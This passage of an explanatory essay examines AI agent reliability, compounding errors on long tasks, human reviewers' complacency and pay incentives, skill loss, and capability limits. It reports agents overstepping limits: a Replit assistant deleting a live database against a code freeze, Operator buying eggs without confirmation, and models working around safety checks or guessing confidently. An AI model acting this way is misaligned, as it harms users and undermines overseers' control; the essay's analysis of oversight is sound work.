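The size of the lag is less certain than its existence. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported from an early draft that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on the general test, GAIA, and one-seventh as fast on customer service. In the final version, the lag is larger on the general test, where reliability has barely improved. Between the two versions, the team added newer models and corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which had scored any task with mixed results as zero. They also closed several loopholes that let agents find GAIA's answers, including copies of the test on public websites.

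### Reliability and harm

Errors can keep falling even when reliability lags. An agent that goes from failing 83% of its tasks to failing 20% makes far fewer errors, regardless of whether it becomes more consistent. Consistency doesn't make an agent safer if it consistently does the wrong thing, though its user may learn which tasks to avoid giving it. Poor reliability matters for accidents mainly because it makes errors harder to anticipate, so whoever checks the work misses more of them.

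The measure most relevant to checking is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The score is the chance that the agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong. A coin toss would score 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent was one of the two lowest scorers.

Suppose an agent gets 20 of every 100 invoices wrong and a clerk has time to check 20. If the agent were always least confident about the invoices it got wrong, the clerk could check those and catch every error. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, the clerk would catch about four. Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but knowing that rate doesn't help the clerk choose which invoices to check.

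The agents mostly handled failed tools and changed data formats well, but several lost accuracy when the same request was reworded with typos and abbreviations like those real users type. Rabanser and colleagues found larger drops on GAIA than on τ-bench. They suggest this is because a customer service agent has only a few possible actions, whereas an agent searching the web can slightly misread a request and end up doing a completely different search.

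The results for safety are much more encouraging. The least accurate agent broke a rule in a third of its tasks and the most accurate in about 1%. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. Safety is the heading, of the four, most closely related to accidents, and these results, like the tests of destructive actions, fit the view that more capable systems cause fewer accidents.

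Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless leave safety out of the overall score, because an average hides rare disasters. The safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of a violation)

An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and does the worst possible thing in the other 1% gets a safety score of 0.99. One agent in the tracker broke a rule in 6% of its tasks, with an average severity of about half the maximum, and scored 0.97. Its overall reliability is 0.86, and averaging in the safety score would have raised that to 0.89 despite its violations. The team therefore treats safety as a separate requirement, so that good scores elsewhere can't offset violations.

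Even the separate score probably understates the worst cases. It gives each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the most serious counts only four times as much as the mildest. In real use, wiping a company's database can cost thousands of times more than getting one refund slightly wrong. The team also used an older AI model, GPT-4o, to judge the violations, and acknowledges that it may be unreliable too.

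### How reliable is reliable enough

*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the early draft, discusses how they could be wrong. One possibility is that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since people may tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors are completely unpredictable. But they think an agent working by itself where the stakes are high would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there.

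Alternatively, reliability may be improving quickly enough in absolute terms. Extending the draft's trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. The draft argues that a straight line is unlikely, because going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

Their tests can't settle this. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 independent successes in a row, and GAIA has 165 tasks. The answer key would also have to be right more than 99.9% of the time, but nearly half of the original airline tasks contained mistakes. When the team removed those tasks, measured safety and predictability improved for almost every agent, because some of the apparent failures had come from mistakes in the test.

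The level of reliability required also depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers have widely adopted coding assistants that are far from perfect, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a good assistant when a person checks its work, but a terrible replacement for that person.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

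In later tests on newer models, one success was again weak evidence that an agent would succeed the next time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) describes repeated runs of agents on the same tasks. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. The share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet, though the models were given the same tasks.

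The average hid nearly all of this instability. On repetition, scores tended to fall for tasks that had originally passed and rise for tasks that had originally failed, so the mean hardly moved. The typical task got almost the same score each time, while scores for a minority varied widely. A user who tries an agent once on each of ten jobs cannot tell which of the successes belong to that minority.

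These tasks were hard, and fewer than one run in five passed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy. The Google team wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants of the question, the average fell to 85.8%. The weakest model scored 18.6%. The five leading models were able to do the tasks, since each got at least one right answer in every group when it had four tries.

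Much of that drop is what repetition alone would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gives four right answers in a row only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The result therefore mostly shows how quickly a 3% error rate adds up over repeated use, rather than some additional weakness in the model.

The exam doesn't measure how often models get easy work wrong in general, because the team kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an agent that only renumbers pages or pays invoices may never need to count mugs. But the exam is useful to someone deciding what to delegate, because it shows that leading models can fail at tasks that people find easy.

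Models also differ greatly in what they do when they don't know something. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models guess, rather than admit they don't know, when they can't answer a factual question correctly. The rates ranged from 4% to 59%.

A higher guessing rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest is wrong 5% of the time, while one that answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest is wrong 6% of the time. The guessing rate matters more for oversight, because users who get "I don't know" look elsewhere, while those who get a confident wrong answer have no reason to check it.

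### The arithmetic of long tasks

A small error rate per step becomes a large chance of failure when an agent has to get many steps right. Fortune (2025) quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that a 1% error rate compounds over 5,000 steps until a correct answer is a matter of chance. The odds would be far worse if any single error ruined the task, because the agent would have only a 50% chance of getting 69 steps right in a row and less than a one in a billion trillion chance of getting 5,000 right. To have a 50% chance over 5,000 steps, it would need an error rate of about one in 7,200.

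The same thing happens when several systems pass work to each other. Kahn describes a study of three medical AI tools with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 97%. Used in a chain, they had a combined reliability of 74%, which is just the three numbers multiplied together. (This assumes that any one tool's error spoils the final result. A doctor's notes can contain a mistake that makes no difference to the diagnosis.)

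For agents, the best-known data come from METR, a research organisation that gives models software and research tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model could explain how success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

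P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Both lengths are in human working time, so an eight-hour task may take the agent much less than eight hours.

A system with a horizon of eight hours completes a quarter of sixteen-hour tasks, because those tasks last two half-lives. Setting P to 0.99 and solving for t gives t = 8 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.116 hours, so the system completes 99% of tasks that take about seven minutes. It completes 99.9% of tasks that take about 42 seconds. To complete 99% of eight-hour tasks, it would need a horizon of about 550 hours, 69 times its current one.

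Ord no longer thinks that the failure rate is constant. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that adds one more number, k, to allow the rate to change during a task:

P(success) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is the original formula. With k below 1, the chance of failing is highest at the start and declines as the task goes on. Every AI model in the data had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had about 0.37. The two versions compare as follows for the system with an eight-hour horizon.

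| Length of task | Success with a constant failure rate (k = 1) | Success with a falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 20% |

The revised formula gives higher success rates for very long tasks and lower ones for short tasks, which people are most likely to delegate without checking. Under this formula, the system reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 25 seconds.

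That figure is uncertain, though. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, or around eight minutes here. The two curves nearly match in the middle, where most of the data are, and separate where success is almost certain. Ord leans slightly towards the shorter estimate but concludes that nobody really knows how long a task can be before these agents' success rate drops below 99%.

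The average failure rate can also fall as a task goes on without the agent getting better at it. If some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length, the average will fall even when the failure rate within each task is constant, because the agent fails most of the hard tasks and the long tasks it completes are disproportionately easy ones.

More capable models have had a lower failure rate throughout a task, but k has hardly changed over the years. Even Claude Opus 4.5, whose failure rate was close to that of humans, had a k similar to other AI models, which puzzled Ord. If k stays the same, the horizon at every level of reliability grows by the same factor. A model that can do tasks twice as long as an earlier model could with 50% success can also do tasks twice as long with 99% success.

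So whether reliability keeps pace is partly up to the user. If the eight-hour system's successor has a horizon of sixteen hours, a user who keeps giving it eight-hour tasks will see success rise from 50% to 63%, using k = 0.6. A user who moves on to sixteen-hour tasks will get more done, but the system will still fail half the time, with twice as much work at stake in each attempt.

METR measures task success rather than damage, and most failed tasks are not accidents. An agent that gives up on a bug after an hour, for example, has only wasted some computing time. The formulas show how the opportunities for harm grow as tasks get longer, but not what share of failures cause harm.

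### Accidents with deployed agents

Accidents outside the laboratory give some idea of which failures do harm. In 2025 a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a company's entire live database, although the user had told it not to change the database during a freeze on code changes. The assistant had permission to make changes, and there was no barrier, such as read-only access, that worked regardless of whether it obeyed. Replit's chief executive apologised. Rabanser and colleagues cite this case, among others, as a reason for their study.

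OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, also took an action its user hadn't authorised in the same year, with much smaller consequences. It could pay for things but was supposed to ask the user to confirm a purchase first. It skipped that step and spent $31 on a dozen eggs. As with the deleted files, the agent's permissions largely determined how much was lost.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have revealed each of these weaknesses before release. They may be right about the general tendency, since testers can check whether an agent still follows a rule after they reword it. But the right test is easier to choose after the accident, and even that test can miss a rare deletion.

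A finished television season was lost, reportedly because an AI agent wiped it, but AI may have had nothing to do with the loss. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed the story on 14 October 2026 from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. The show was *The Challenge*, a reality series due to start a month later on the broadcaster TV4. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources blamed an agent that the production company had let into the server, and said that many hundreds of days of work were lost. TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown and said that it knew nothing about any involvement of AI.

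Tom's Hardware and others spread the story abroad, although Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated AI's role as disputed from the first day. Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (2026) reported that two days later TV4 was blaming human error and a failed backup. Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) then reported that the broadcaster flatly denied that an agent had deleted the footage.

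On either account, the editors have to cut the season again, the premiere has moved to 2027, and there was no working backup. Only the cause is in dispute. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, and the unnamed sources may too, but the public evidence doesn't justify counting the loss as an accident caused by AI.

### Why incidents can't be turned into a rate

Stories like these make it tempting to ask whether AI accidents are becoming more common. The number that reach the public is a product of three things:

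reported accidents = uses × accidents per use × share of accidents reported

Only the accident rate per use shows how safe the systems are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers report 20 deletions by AI agents one year and 60 the next. If people used agents ten times as much in the second year, and the share of deletions reported stayed the same, the accident rate fell by 70%. If use only doubled, the rate rose by half. If use didn't change but journalists were three times as likely to report a deletion, the rate stayed the same.

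The television season shows that a report can also name the wrong cause. This can happen in either direction. A company that lost data to an agent may prefer to call the loss a technical fault, and one that lost data to a careless employee may prefer to blame an agent.

Airlines and Waymo avoid most of this by counting departures and miles, but no one publishes an equivalent total for AI agents. Anthropic's figure for how often a model worked around safety checks is measured against a total, but it covers only the company's own staff.

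Dividing database deletions by the total number of agent tasks would understate the risk to a company that gives an agent access to its live systems, because most tasks could never delete a database. A more useful figure would be deletions per session in which the agent had permission to delete live data. Developers and hosting companies probably have logs from which they could estimate this.

Even then, the rate of rare accidents would be very uncertain. If a hosting company recorded one wrongful deletion in 50,000 such sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. A customer running 1,000 sessions a day might expect a deletion every nine days at the first rate, but less than once in five years at the second.

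News reports are also a poor guide to how much a safeguard helps. The losses that attract attention tend to involve a missing or broken backup. When an agent deletes a folder and someone restores it ten minutes later, the incident usually doesn't make the news. Measuring how much backups help would require counting those deletions too.

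## Whether people still catch errors once errors are rare

A backup limits the damage after an AI system makes an error, but a person who checks the system's work can stop the error before it does any. Many companies rely on such checks. At Google, for example, AI generates about three-quarters of new code and engineers approve it (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, *Managing the Human Fallback*, 2026).

Reviewers may get worse at catching errors as the system gets better. If they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, this offsets part of the improvement, and in some cases more errors could get through than before.

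### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Companies install automatic controls because the controls do the job better than human operators. They then ask the operators to watch the controls and take over if something goes wrong.

Bainbridge doubted that people could catch rare errors well. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose their skills when they don't use them, and they need more skill than usual in an emergency, when the plant is behaving strangely. Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems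 may need the most training.

A plant operator can learn what the temperature should be at each stage, but an AI agent is harder to watch in that whoever gives it a goal leaves it to decide how to get there. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that this autonomy strains traditional means of human oversight.

People show automation complacency when they monitor a system less closely than they should because it usually works. A related problem, automation bias, is following a system's wrong advice or overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found them in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A company is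 therefore unlikely to solve the problem by telling reviewers to be careful or by adding a second reviewer.

Complacency appeared when people had other tasks competing for their attention. Someone whose only job is to check one agent may be less prone to it, but most people use agents so they can do other things.

### The arithmetic of uncaught errors

Suppose a system makes errors in 10% of cases and its reviewers catch 90% of those errors. Errors then get through in 1% of cases. Now suppose a better system makes errors in 2% of cases, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch 20% of them. Errors then get through in 1.6% of cases. The better system errs a fifth as often, yet 60% more errors get through. Its reviewers would have to catch at least half of its errors to let through no more than before.

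With invented numbers, the share of cases in which an error gets through could change like this as a system improves:

| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Cases in which an error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 60% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.95% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |

Risk rises and then falls here, even though the system improves at every step. Once the error rate drops below 1%, fewer errors would get through than at the start even if the reviewers stopped checking altogether. So complacency alone can raise risk above its starting level only over a limited range of error rates.

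Reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors even if they try as hard as ever. A better system probably stops making the obvious mistakes first, and the remaining mistakes may also be hard for people to spot.

### Paying people to check

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described what they called the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI errors become rarer, a company has to pay reviewers more to make it worth their effort to check work that is almost always right. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the company may respond by delaying the AI system or by accepting occasional failures without any review. It may even prefer a less reliable system because that keeps people alert.

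*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result. In its model, a reviewer can check the AI's output or submit it unchanged. The company can't see how hard the reviewer tries, so it pays the reviewer based on whether the final output is correct.

The simplest version is a payment, R, for each correct output. If the AI is wrong with probability p, and checking catches a share q of its errors, then checking makes a correct output more likely by only p × q. A reviewer who cares only about pay and effort will check if

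R × p × q ≥ c

where c is what the effort of checking one output is worth to the reviewer. Suppose that c is $1 and that checking catches 90% of errors. The company then has to pay about $11 per correct output when the AI errs in 10% of cases, $111 when it errs in 1% and $1,111 when it errs in 0.1%. It pays this for every correct output, including all those that the AI got right by itself.

A company could try a cleverer scheme, such as a bonus for a month with no mistakes. Yin and colleagues proved that the cost of any scheme that depends only on accuracy still grows without limit as errors become rarer, although the minimum cost they derive grows much more slowly than a payment per correct output. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the minimum is proportional to log(1/p), where p is the error rate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the minimum triples, while the payment per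 correct output grows a hundredfold.

In the model, pay can't fall below zero. If a company could fine reviewers $1,111 for each missed error, its average cost would stay at about $1 per output, but few people would accept the job. Real reviewers may also check because they take pride in their work or fear losing their jobs. Those motives probably weaken too when a reviewer can skip checks for years undetected.

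Yin and colleagues propose that the company replace a small share of the AI's outputs with wrong ones, which they call sentinel tasks, and pay a bonus to reviewers who correct them. If the company plants errors in 5% of outputs, the reviewer in the example will check for a bonus of about $22 per planted error caught. This costs an average of $1 per output, however rarely the AI itself goes wrong. In their experiments on data labelling, the scheme gave a better trade-off between cost and error than standard methods.

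Planting errors works only if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones. A company can reuse mistakes its AI made in the past, but a new model may make different mistakes, and reviewers could become good at finding the wrong kind. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. This objection is weaker here, since the company tells reviewers that it plants errors. Planting errors is also harder when an agent acts on live systems, because the company has to make sure a planted mistake does no harm if the reviewer misses it.

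Some experimental evidence suggests that well-aimed rewards help. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement was likely to add most improved the joint performance of people and AI. They also made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer tasks.

### Overestimating the system

A well-paid reviewer may still check too little if they overestimate the system. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows that this misjudgment can make a person and an AI system achieve less together as the system improves.

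In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours to spend on projects. Each project takes t₀ hours to set up, after which the AI attempts it and the worker spends t hours checking and correcting the result. The AI fails with probability e^(−αs), where s is its scale and α is how effectively scale turns into success. If it fails, the worker fails to fix the result with probability e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is

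hours × (1 − e^(−αs − t)) ÷ (t + t₀)

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows the AI's scale but not the true α, so they choose the t that would produce the most successes if their guess, α̂, were correct.

If the guess is right, a larger AI never reduces the number of successes. If it is too low, the worker wastes time on unnecessary checks, so the gains come more slowly. If it is too high, the worker checks too little. The number of successes then falls as the AI grows over part of the range of scale, provided the ratio of the guess to the true value, α̂/α, is above a threshold. This threshold is greater than 1 and depends on the set-up time. At some scales the worker would do better with no AI.

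An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the worker has 100 hours, each project takes an hour to set up, and the worker's guess is three times the true value. Solving the model gives these results:

| AI's success rate by itself | Rate the worker believes | Minutes of checking per project | Successes | Failures | Successes with an accurate belief | Failures with an accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
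| 0% | 0% | 69 | 32 | 15 | 32 | 15 |
| 10% | 27% | 40 | 32 | 28 | 33 | 17 |
| 20% | 49% | 3 | 23 | 73 | 36 | 20 |
| 30% | 66% | 0 | 30 | 70 | 38 | 24 |
| 50% | 88% | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With an AI that succeeds 20% of the time, the overconfident worker nearly stops checking and completes 23 projects, compared with 32 without AI. Once the AI succeeds half the time, overconfidence no longer matters, because even a worker who judged the AI accurately would skip the checks and start another project.

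That last result depends on workers losing only time when a project fails. Qi and Wang model output, but for accidents the failures matter more. These rise from 15 to 50 even for a worker who knows exactly how good the AI is, because the worker takes on more projects and checks each one less. Teaching people what a system can really do protects their output, but it may not reduce accidents unless they also bear the consequences of the failures.

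People do misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, but still believed afterwards the tools had saved them time. The experiment measured speed rather than missed errors, and today's tools are far better.

Qi and Wang doubt that experience can fully correct such beliefs. Developers release new models within months, and a model that is excellent at one task may be poor at the next. People who overrule an AI system often never learn whether it was right. Some employers also judge staff by how much they use AI, which rewards them for relying on it.

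### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who is paid enough and has accurate beliefs may still have lost the ability to recognise an error. Singh and colleagues model a company that decides how much to involve its workers in a job that AI does better. Involving them lowers output now but maintains the skill the company needs when the AI fails.

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, uses the same approach to work out how much involvement is enough. People gain skill by dealing with cases in which the AI fails, and lose it on cases they leave to the AI. Let h be the share of cases that people work themselves and π the AI's failure rate, with φ and γ as the speeds of learning and forgetting. Skill stays level when the gain equals the loss:

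φ × π × h = γ × (1 − h), so h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

As the AI's failure rate (π) falls, people have fewer failures to learn from, so the share of cases they must work themselves (h) rises. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox. The formula gives a share of 75% for software development, at a failure rate of 30%, and 92% for radiology, at a failure rate of 10%. If the radiology AI failed in only 1% of cases, people would have to work 99% of cases themselves, and there would be little point in having the AI.

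Bauer calculated these percentages, rather than measuring them, using values for φ and γ chosen to roughly fit published evidence. The results depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. That seems wrong for a radiologist who reads a scan unaided, because they get practice whether or not the AI would have misread it. When Bauer assumes instead that people learn half as much from checking a correct output as from a failure, the share for radiology drops to 67% and could never rise above 69%, however rare failures became.

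*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a different model and predicts that doing just 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most human skill. With answers as far apart as 20% and 92%, a hospital can't use these models to decide how much practice its staff need.

Companies may not want to provide even a little practice. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a company is less likely to need its workers' skill when its AI is more reliable, which weakens one of its reasons for maintaining that skill. The company could therefore cut practice when its workers need more of it.

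The best-known clinical evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. They measured how often doctors who had each done more than 2,000 procedures found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After hospitals introduced AI to help find adenomas, the detection rate in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Lost skill would explain that drop, but the study was observational. Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that it can't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. Bauer adds that other researchers have disputed the causal reading and that the paper carries a correction. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes.

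Gan and Gan model an organisation that checks work with both people and an automated checker. A better checker makes human skill less useful on ordinary days, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. In their numerical example, improving the checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. But when the checker first stops working, the staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the organisation with the worse checker.

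Going by those four figures alone, the better checker still lets fewer errors through overall unless it is out of action almost a fifth of the time. The danger is that many errors get through at once during a breakdown, before anyone has had time to retrain.

Regulators require reactor operators and airline pilots to practise so that they keep their skills. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan estimate that keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors during any breakdown would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker.

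### Nurses with misleading advice

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the university's experiment on how people respond to AI advice of varying quality. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten past intensive-care cases. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and test results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes pointing out relevant data, both, or neither. They then rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10.

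The researchers scored participants on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A 100% loss means participants couldn't tell emergencies from other cases, and a larger loss means they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

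On their own, nurses easily handled some of the cases that the AI got wrong. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the notes pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They don't think participants were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI.

Such tools may still be worth using in hospitals despite those figures. At the middle of each range, a very good prediction helps a little over half as much as a very bad one hurts, so the tool would help on average if very good predictions were more than about twice as common as very bad ones. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied a similar warning system among 9,938 patients at one hospital.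 They linked it to a 10.4-percentage-point drop in the share of patients who needed a rapid-response team, moved to intensive care or suffered a cardiac or respiratory arrest. That study was also observational, but it followed real patients, while the Ohio State participants were mostly students rating old cases.

Bauer cites a similar result from radiology. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. This is almost exactly the 20% catch rate in the earlier arithmetic, which had looked pessimistic.

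Neither experiment shows that people catch a smaller share of errors *because* errors have become rarer. To test that, researchers would have to give groups systems with different error rates and compare the share of errors each group caught. The evidence that people follow wrong advice is strong. The claim that they do so more as systems improve is plausible, but it rests mostly on the older vigilance research and on the models. Anthropic's staff did supervise Mythos Preview less than its predecessors, but nobody has published how many more errors they missed as a result.

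### Whether a person has to do the checking

Many people would answer that humans are the wrong choice of checker for a very reliable system. A supervisor can make results worse by overruling the system when it is right. Suppose the system errs in 2% of cases and the supervisor catches 20% of those errors but also spoils 1% of the correct outputs. The final error rate is

2% × 0.8 + 98% × 0.01 ≈ 2.6%

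which is higher than with no supervisor at all. A supervisor this inattentive does more harm than good if they spoil more than about one correct output in 245.

This seems to happen in practice. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 review of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI often did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, especially when that was the AI. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues the same year, giving doctors access to a language model didn't improve their diagnoses, although the model did well by itself.

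These studies compare average scores, but a supervisor who lowers the average might still prevent a disaster. A company could keep that benefit by limiting the supervisor to pausing irreversible actions, such as large payments or deletions. A wrong decision would then usually cause a delay rather than turn a correct output into an incorrect one.

Automated checkers stay thorough when errors are rare, without needing a bonus. One that caught 90% of the errors in the 2% system would let through 0.2%, compared with 1.6% for the complacent reviewers. This holds only if the checker's blind spots differ from the system's. If the checker is a similar AI model that shares half of the system's mistakes, at least 1% will get through. This is a serious limitation, because Hägele and colleagues cited evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

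A checker can also fail without anyone noticing. Gan and Gan give the example of software that compiles normally even though the security scanner failed to analyse it. Bainbridge asked in 1983 who would notice when an alarm system wasn't working, and the same question applies to any alarm added to monitor the first.

A company can also have people check only the cases most likely to be wrong. Knowledge at Wharton reports that oversight becomes cheaper when people can predict where an AI system will fail, so a system with known weak spots can be easier to manage than one that is equally good at everything. Waymo's cars do something similar when they ask remote staff for advice, though their low crash rates don't show how much the advice helps.

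Targeted review helps partly because the reviewer sees errors more often. Suppose a system processes 1,000 invoices and gets 20 wrong. If it flags 100 invoices and those include 16 of the errors, the reviewer finds a mistake in about one invoice in six, instead of one in 50. In the payment model above, the pay per correct output needed to keep the reviewer checking falls by seven-eighths. A reviewer who catches 90% of the flagged errors leaves between five and six in the whole batch, including the four the system didn't flag. A complacent reviewer who looks at everything leaves 16.

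However, the system has to identify which of its answers are doubtful, and the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests was barely better at this than chance. The 100 invoices such an agent flagged would contain only two or three of the 20 errors. The reviewer would again be looking for something rare, and would never see most of the errors.

None of this helps when an agent does its damage before a reviewer can step in, as with the one that deleted 48,000 files. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would work for failures that fast. Bainbridge advised against building the plant if engineers couldn't provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

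## Whether one upper capability limit can keep accident risk low

Bainbridge advised against building a plant that nobody can safely supervise. A counterpart in AI policy is a capability limit set by governments or by AI companies acting together. The earlier invoice example shows why a single limit is poorly suited to keeping accident risk low.

In that example, expected monthly harm was $500 at an error rate of 5%, $100 at 1%, $8,000 at 0.1% (once the company let the system send payments) and $80 at 0.001%. If the company can tolerate $200 a month, only the systems with error rates of 1% and 0.001% are acceptable. No upper capability limit can allow only those two, because it also allows every less capable system. A limit high enough to allow the 0.001% system also allows the 0.1% system, and any limit that allows the 1% system also allows the 5% one.

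Part of this problem is theoretical, because a company that can get the 1% system has little reason to use the 5% one. A limit just above the 1% system would therefore hold harm at $100 in practice. The main danger is setting the limit a little too high. If it fell between the 0.1% and 0.001% systems, the company could be left with $8,000 of harm a month, unable to buy the system that would reduce it to $80.

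Those four figures also mix two things, how good the system is and what the company lets it do. Separating them gives a simpler picture:

| Error rate | Monthly harm if it only drafts entries | Monthly harm if it sends payments |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | $400,000 |
| 1% | $100 | $80,000 |
| 0.1% | $10 | $8,000 |
| 0.001% | $0.10 | $80 |

Harm now falls steadily down each column. The 1% and 0.1% systems pass as drafters and fail as payers, so nobody can call either of them safe or unsafe without knowing the job. For a tolerable harm of $200, the highest acceptable error rate is

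e = 200 ÷ (N × u × s)

where N, u and s are the number of invoices, the uncaught share and the severity, as before. That gives 2% for drafting and 0.0025%, or one invoice in 40,000, for sending payments. Each job therefore needs a minimum level of reliability, whereas a capability limit sets a maximum level of ability.

### Reasons to have a limit anyway

An upper limit on capability doesn't depend on every user's restraint. Millions of people and companies decide what to let AI agents do, and some will decide badly, but they can't let a system handle their payments if nobody has built it. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so inspectors would have far fewer places to check than if they monitored users.

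Inspectors could also check whether a model is within the limit before it is deployed. A developer can measure a model's general ability in the laboratory, but harm in use depends on customers the developer may not know.

A capability limit also reduces the worst damage a system can do when it goes wrong, but only up to a point, because the damage also depends on what the system is permitted to do. The ordinary trading software that cost Knight Capital $440 million would have been far below any capability limit, but it had permission to place orders by itself.

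A limit makes most sense for dangers that rise steadily with capability. Redwood Research's guesses at the risk of AI takeover, for example, rise from 0.25% to 25% as systems automate more AI research. If those guesses are roughly right, a limit could be worthwhile even though it keeps some accident-prone systems in use for longer. Accepting more everyday accidents to reduce the risk of a catastrophe is reasonable, but it is a different argument from saying that the limit prevents accidents.

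### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI suggested limits of this kind in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, then

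loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss is better. A loss of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

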